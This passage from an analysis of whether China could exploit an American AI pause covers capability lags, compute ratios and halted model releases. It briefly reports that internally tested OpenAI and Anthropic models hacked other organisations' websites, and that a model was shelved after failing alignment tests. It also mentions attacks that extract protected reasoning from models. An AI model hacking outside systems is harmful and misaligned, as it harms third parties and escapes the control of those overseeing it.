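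OpenAI's strongest protection arrived too late for this test. In the company's own trials, attacks extracted protected reasoning from GPT-6 Astra, released in September, 54.0% of the time, but from GPT-6.2 Astra only 0.2% of the time. OpenAI published these results in *Combatting adversarial distillation* on 20 November, four weeks after K3.1 Pro came out. They don't show whether Moonshot took anything from GPT-6 Astra, but its rivals' defences were clearly not all in place when it trained K3.1 Pro.

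A better test would be a Chinese flagship model whose developer did all its post-training after the American defences were in place, preferably with a known stock of older data. Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5 might have come close. But if it arrives late or disappoints, the cause could be the new American rule on foreign computing power rather than the defences.

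## Whether China could exploit an American pause

If American companies stopped building stronger models and Chinese companies carried on, China would probably match the best public American models in five to ten months. Building a useful lead would take longer. How much longer depends on how fast Chinese labs improve without a stronger model to follow, and on how good American labs' unreleased models are.

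The idea of an American slowdown gained powerful supporters in 2026. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in July asking the US government to help "pace" the industry. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had already publicly opposed the idea.

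### Stopping training or stopping releases

If American companies stopped training, Chinese labs would have a fixed level to catch up to and could keep learning from the best American models on sale. If the companies stopped only their releases, they could keep improving their models in private, and Chinese labs would have no new American models to learn from. The gap between public models would probably shrink in both cases, but under a release halt the gap between the labs' best models, including unreleased ones, could grow.

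Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research group Forethought, defines pacing as running frontier research below full speed, for example by capping the compute that labs spend on it, while still deploying AI. A complete halt to training would go much further, so China's gain from a halt is roughly the most it could gain from pacing.

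The calculations below assume that Chinese developers would keep going during an American pause, and there is some support for this. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a Hong Kong forum on 2 December 2026 that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). China's government dismissed Amodei's plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). But in CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, rejects the claim that China would keep going and win if America slowed down. If he is right, a pause would set the United States back less than calculated below.

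### How long China would need to match the frontier

The time China needs to match a frozen frontier is the forward-looking lag, the gap in points divided by China's speed. In July 2026, scaling01 estimated Kimi K3's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) at 155.5. The best American model anyone could then place on the scale was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at about 161, a figure converted from Anthropic's internal version of the index. Moonshot's models had been gaining 13.8 points a year, so the lag in months was

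12 × 5.5 ÷ 13.8 ≈ 4.8 months

At half that speed, Moonshot would need 9.6 months. Moonshot would match Mythos Preview in early December 2026 at full speed, or in early May 2027 at half speed, if the count starts from K3's launch on 16 July.

scaling01's published forecasts look longer, mainly because they count from 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. K3 came out more than three months later.

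| Trend line | Date it reaches 161 | Months after Mythos Preview (90% interval) | Months after K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 23 December 2026 | 8.6 (7.1–10.6) | 5.3 |
| Z.ai | 31 December 2026 | 8.8 (6.6–12.5) | 5.5 |
| Best Chinese models | 7 March 2027 | 11.0 (8.7–14.4) | 7.7 |

The national trend gives the latest date. There is no guarantee that Moonshot and Z.ai will keep up their faster pace.

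Epoch AI's September 2026 scores hardly change the answer. K3's score rose to 157.3, and the model to match is now Claude Fable 5, at 162.5. Closing the 5.2-point gap would take 4.5 months at Moonshot's pace, nine months at half that pace, and 5.3 months at about 12 points a year, the pace of the best Chinese models between DeepSeek-R1 and K3. K3's score is uncertain by about 2.5 points either way, which alone widens the 4.5-month estimate to a range of 2.4 to 6.8 months.

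Kimi K3.1 Pro offers a partial check. On Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, it scored higher than any closed model that was publicly available before September. Fable 5 came out on 9 June and K3.1 Pro on 23 October, so by that measure China also took 4.5 months to pass Fable 5. The agreement is partly luck, because the two indexes measure different things, and Fable 5 still scored slightly higher on Surge AI's finance tasks. American companies also kept releasing models during those months, so Moonshot still had stronger models to learn from.

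These figures cover only public models, but American companies would also have their unreleased models during a halt to training. In November 2026, Anthropic had an unreleased model that scored 6.9 points higher on its internal index than Fable 5.2, its best public model. If a pause began with an unreleased model this far ahead and the same public gap as in September, China would have to gain 12.1 points to catch up. That would take 10.5 months at full speed and 21 months at half speed. This assumes that a point on Anthropic's index is worth about as much as a point on Epoch AI's, and that Chinese labs have no unreleased models similarly far ahead of their public ones.

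### Pauses of 6, 12 and 24 months

The table shows how far ahead (+) or behind (−) China would be at the end of a pause, measured in months of American progress at the usual rate of 14 points a year. Full speed is Moonshot's rate of 13.8 points a year. "Full, then half" means China moves at full speed until it catches up and at half speed afterwards, when it has no better model to learn from.

| American lead at the start | Chinese speed | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
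|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 points (public models only) | Full | +1 | +7 | +19 |
| 5.2 points | Full, then half | +1 | +4 | +10 |
| 5.2 points | Half | −2 | +1 | +7 |
| 12.1 points (with an unreleased model) | Full | −4 | +1 | +13 |
| 12.1 points | Full, then half | −4 | +1 | +7 |
| 12.1 points | Half | −7 | −4 | +1 |

A six-month pause would bring China level at best. A two-year pause would put it ahead in every row, usually by a lot. The result of a 12-month pause depends most on the assumptions, and ranges from four months behind to seven months ahead.

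Building a useful lead would therefore take China considerably longer than matching the frontier. A six-month lead equals seven points, which China would need six months to gain at full speed or 12 at half speed. Starting 5.2 points behind, China would need about 11 months to match the frozen frontier and then build that lead at full speed, 17 months if it slowed to half speed after drawing level, and 21 months at half speed throughout.

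The same sum works for a slowdown, except that the American frontier keeps moving:

months to match = 12 × gap ÷ (Chinese points per year − American points per year)

If American companies slowed to seven points a year, half their usual speed, China would close a 5.2-point gap in about nine months. If they slowed to three quarters of their usual speed, it would take 19 months. In either case, the United States would be a little under five months behind its original schedule when China caught up, about the same as with a complete halt, so spreading the slowdown out wouldn't provide more time for safety work before then.

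Amodei accepts a limit of this kind. Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?* that Amodei argues companies in democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over Chinese projects. But Amodei also writes that even an extra year or two before AI becomes critically capable would greatly reduce the risk. A lead of five months, or even ten, is too short for a year's delay. His plan therefore depends on lengthening the lead or persuading China to slow down as well, and he asks for both. Stan reports that Amodei wants Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad.

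In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei imagined that the United States had a two-year lead and might use six months of it for safety. The same share of a 4.5-month lead would be about five weeks.

### Why China might gain quickly

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, is one of the best-known people to warn that American restraint would help China. When Kimi K3 came out in July, he complained that the United States was hampering itself with bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race", he wrote, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*.

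Two months later, though, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he objected to the antitrust exemption and government approval process they wanted in return. He may not have expected them to do it. Even so, his main complaint seems to be about government control, so his July warning is weaker evidence against a voluntary slowdown than it first appears.

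Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said in September that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China, according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) opposes the company's plan.

The short lag is evidence that China could exploit an American pause. Chinese labs took 6.5 months on average, and at most 9.4 months, to match ten earlier American records. Chinese labs can also build on each other's published methods, even if American labs publish nothing.

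China probably has enough chips for the next step too. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that China's total computing power matters less than whether a single Chinese lab can gather enough of it. It concludes that China had access to enough chips to match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips, and could perhaps keep up as American clusters grew to 300,000–500,000.

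A training run of 10²⁶ operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models each needed, would take about 81 million GPU-hours at the efficiency DeepSeek reported for V3's main training run. That is 34 days on 100,000 H800s, or 67 days on 50,000. A well-supplied Chinese lab could therefore complete a single run of that size, although the experiments before it may use far more chips.

Amodei's reason for wanting to slow down may be the most worrying part of the case. He writes that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. If so, Chinese labs could also speed up as their models improve, and estimates based on their past pace would be too low.

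K3 was already useful for some of this work. scaling01 reports that it was level with Fable 5 at the top of KernelBench, which tests how well a model writes kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip. A lab has to test each new design in experiments, and better kernels make those experiments faster and cheaper, which is especially valuable to a lab that is short of chips.

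If AI help doubled China's speed, a 12-month pause would have the same effect as a 24-month pause in the table. China would end up 19 months ahead, starting from the public gap. Nobody has shown that Chinese labs have sped up that much. But a pause would require American labs to leave their own AI researchers idle, or at least stop them from working on stronger models, just as Chinese labs were getting AI researchers of similar quality.

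Chinese labs may also spend less time on safety. Hajdari writes that many of them lack the computing power for extensive safety training and have concentrated on raw capability. According to scaling01, more thorough safety testing by American labs could add another month to the true gap. During a pause meant for safety work, spending less time on safety would give Chinese labs an advantage.

### Why catching up might not lead to overtaking

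Supporters of a pause reply that a follower can't keep up the same speed once it has nobody to follow. mtslive's *America First* points out that the popular claim that Chinese labs advance mainly by training on American models is hard to reconcile with the equally popular claim that they would race ahead during a pause. If they do depend on American models, they can't easily race ahead when those models stop improving, and a slowdown in the United States alone might slow AI progress worldwide without a treaty.

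The author calls this speculation and acknowledges that Chinese labs have also invented techniques that American labs now use. The DeepSeek researchers who expected a longer lag without distillation did not expect Chinese progress to stop. The argument is stronger for a halt to releases than for a halt to training. Under a training halt, Chinese labs could keep distilling the best public models until they matched them, and only then would they lose that help. The "full, then half" rows in the table describe this case, but half speed is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how fast a Chinese lab improves as the overall leader.

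Projections that assume no pause don't settle this either. On the ECI, scaling01's trend lines never cross, because Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year (18.1 without Mythos Preview) and OpenAI 14.3. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the same writer projected that Moonshot would overtake Anthropic in February 2027 and that Chinese models as a group would overtake American ones in late 2027. The second forecast used scores from July, before Artificial Analysis changed its tests and the measured gap widened. It also assumes that Chinese labs would keep improving as quickly once they no longer had a leader to follow.

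Limited access to chips is a stronger reason to expect a slowdown, and Chinese executives have cited it themselves. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in July 2024 that money had never been the problem for his company, but that bans on shipments of advanced chips were. In May 2025 Wang Qi, then a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, called limited computing resources the most severe problem. Liang has also said that restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, that would amount to a delay of five to nine months.

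The shortage should matter more the longer a pause lasts. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* found that China could match the training runs of its time, but it also expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, will still be behind the cutting edge in 2027 and 2028. SMIC lacks the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, has ever made them. CNAS (2025) predicted that the gap between the United States and China would widen as export controls took hold.

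If the American frontier were frozen, China would not need millions of chips to match it, since better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for each level of capability every year. China would need the full computing power for bigger models only when it tried to move beyond that frontier. This supports the idea that a chip shortage would do less to stop China from catching up than to slow it down afterwards.

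Parrack makes the fullest argument that the United States can afford to slow down. In his view, its real advantage is about nine times as much AI computing power as China, rather than a few months' lead in research. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when the two labs' models are equally capable. The gain is less than 3.5-fold because many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, so a lab can't run them all at once. His figures fit a rule in which speed grows with the square root of compute:

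√3.5 ≈ 1.9

By this rule, an American lab could match its Chinese rival's research speed with 29% of its compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. If it spent twice as much compute on research as its rival, it would be about 1.4 times as fast and still have 43% of its compute left. This is a strong argument for slowing down a little, but it applies much less to a complete halt, in which the American lab would do none of that research.

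Parrack also considers the objection that China could try to make up for its shortage by pooling its chips in one project. With a nine-to-one ratio, however, any American company with more than a ninth of America's computing power would still have more than all of China. The ratio is uncertain. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77% of the world's AI computing power and China 12%, a ratio of 6.4. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at ten.

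America's larger supply of chips would also make it harder for China to exploit a better model. A company needs chips to run a model for customers, and an army would need them to run one at scale. By Parrack's estimate, the United States has nine times as much computing power as China. If China spent half of its computing power on research and the United States spent the same amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for running AI. Even if three American labs each spent that much on research, the ratio would still be 15. RAND similarly concluded in May 2025 that China could match individual American models but lacked the computing power to deploy AI as widely as the United States.

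A Chinese lead could still be harmful. Amodei fears that China could use one to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard replies that drones also depend on factories, minerals, engineers and supply chains, and that a small lead on a leaderboard doesn't amount to military domination. The importance of a lead depends on whether it lets one side do something specific that the other can't stop, such as a cyberattack on the other's infrastructure. But China is strong in manufacturing, and Hajdari notes that it has overtaken the United States in the rollout of robots, so for drones it might need a smaller lead in models than the United States would.

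Kyle Chan testified at a House hearing in April 2026 that the United States would hold "the decisive advantage" if the outcome depended only on compute and the race to human-level AI. The argument that China could gain quickly from an American pause is strongest where other factors also matter, or where a single cyberattack needs only a modest number of chips.

### Whether American companies could win back the lead

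American companies would keep their staff, data centres and customers during a pause, so they could start training again if China pulled ahead, but they might not catch up quickly. In the first row of the table, China leads by 8.6 points after a 12-month pause. If American labs then returned to OpenAI's earlier pace of 14.3 points a year while China kept gaining 13.8, closing the gap would take about 17 years. It would take two years at Anthropic's pace without Mythos Preview, and about nine months at its fastest measured pace.

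These calculations probably overstate the difficulty, because American labs would now be the followers and would have more chips than before. According to an estimate in the paper behind the ECI, increased training compute accounts for a little under half of the frontier's yearly progress. If American companies kept adding chips during a 12-month halt, larger training runs afterward could recover about six of the 14 points they would normally have gained that year. But Chinese labs would keep improving their models during those runs, and investors might not pay for so many new chips during a halt.

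American companies could also copy Chinese labs. If the best Chinese model had open weights, as K3 does, they could download it and train it further, so most of China's lead would disappear almost immediately. Chinese labs might withhold their best weights once they were ahead, as Alibaba has sometimes done, but American labs could still study published methods or distil Chinese models.

Whether China could exploit a pause depends largely on export controls. In one of two scenarios Anthropic has described for 2028, China overtakes the United States with the help of American computing power. Parrack treats the failure of export controls as a serious objection to his argument. If a pause made Washington more willing to sell chips to China, or if American data centres rented their unused capacity to Chinese labs, the United States would lose much of the advantage that lets it pause without being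 overtaken.

### Two halted releases

The US government twice restricted access to leading American models in 2026. On 12 June it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its best models, Mythos and Fable, from the market. They returned on 1 July after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026). Parekh notes that the government then also restricted access to OpenAI's best models.

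K3's release 15 days after the withdrawal ended is weak evidence that China took advantage of it, because Moonshot must have done most of the work on K3 before June. At 13.8 points a year, a lab gains about 0.7 points in 19 days, far less than the uncertainty in K3's score. No Chinese model clearly raised the country's ECI record during the withdrawal.

The withdrawal also gave Chinese labs less time with Anthropic's best models. Fable 5 was available for about three days before the withdrawal and for 15 days between its return and K3's launch. If Moonshot used Fable 5's answers to train K3, as American officials say, it had about 18 days to collect them through the public service, roughly half the 37 days between Fable 5's first release and K3's launch.

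The other case was OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the model, planned for October, because it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. GPT-6 Astra was therefore still OpenAI's best public model when K3.1 Pro narrowly overtook it on the Artificial Analysis index in October. GPT-6.1 Astra might have kept OpenAI ahead of K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 still ranked above both K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra, so the United States kept its overall lead. By late November OpenAI had released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

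Neither case shows what would happen if American labs stopped training. Anthropic released the stronger Fable 5.1 two months after its models returned, and OpenAI had a successor to the shelved model within two months. A company that withholds a model can still use it for research, study its failures and train the next one, while Chinese rivals can't distil it. Under a training halt, the company couldn't train a successor, but rivals could still distil any models that stayed available. Each interruption also affected only some American companies, and the lull in Chinese flagship releases that autumn makes any Chinese gain from the second one harder to see.

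American companies have also briefly halted training. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July that models they were testing internally had hacked other organisations' websites. Both companies paused training on new models, then largely restarted it once they had stronger safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release together delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

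These halts are closer to the pause under debate, but they were probably too short to reveal much. Moonshot would gain about one ECI point in four weeks, too little to distinguish from noise. Both American companies also released stronger models by September, so China never had a fixed frontier to catch up with.
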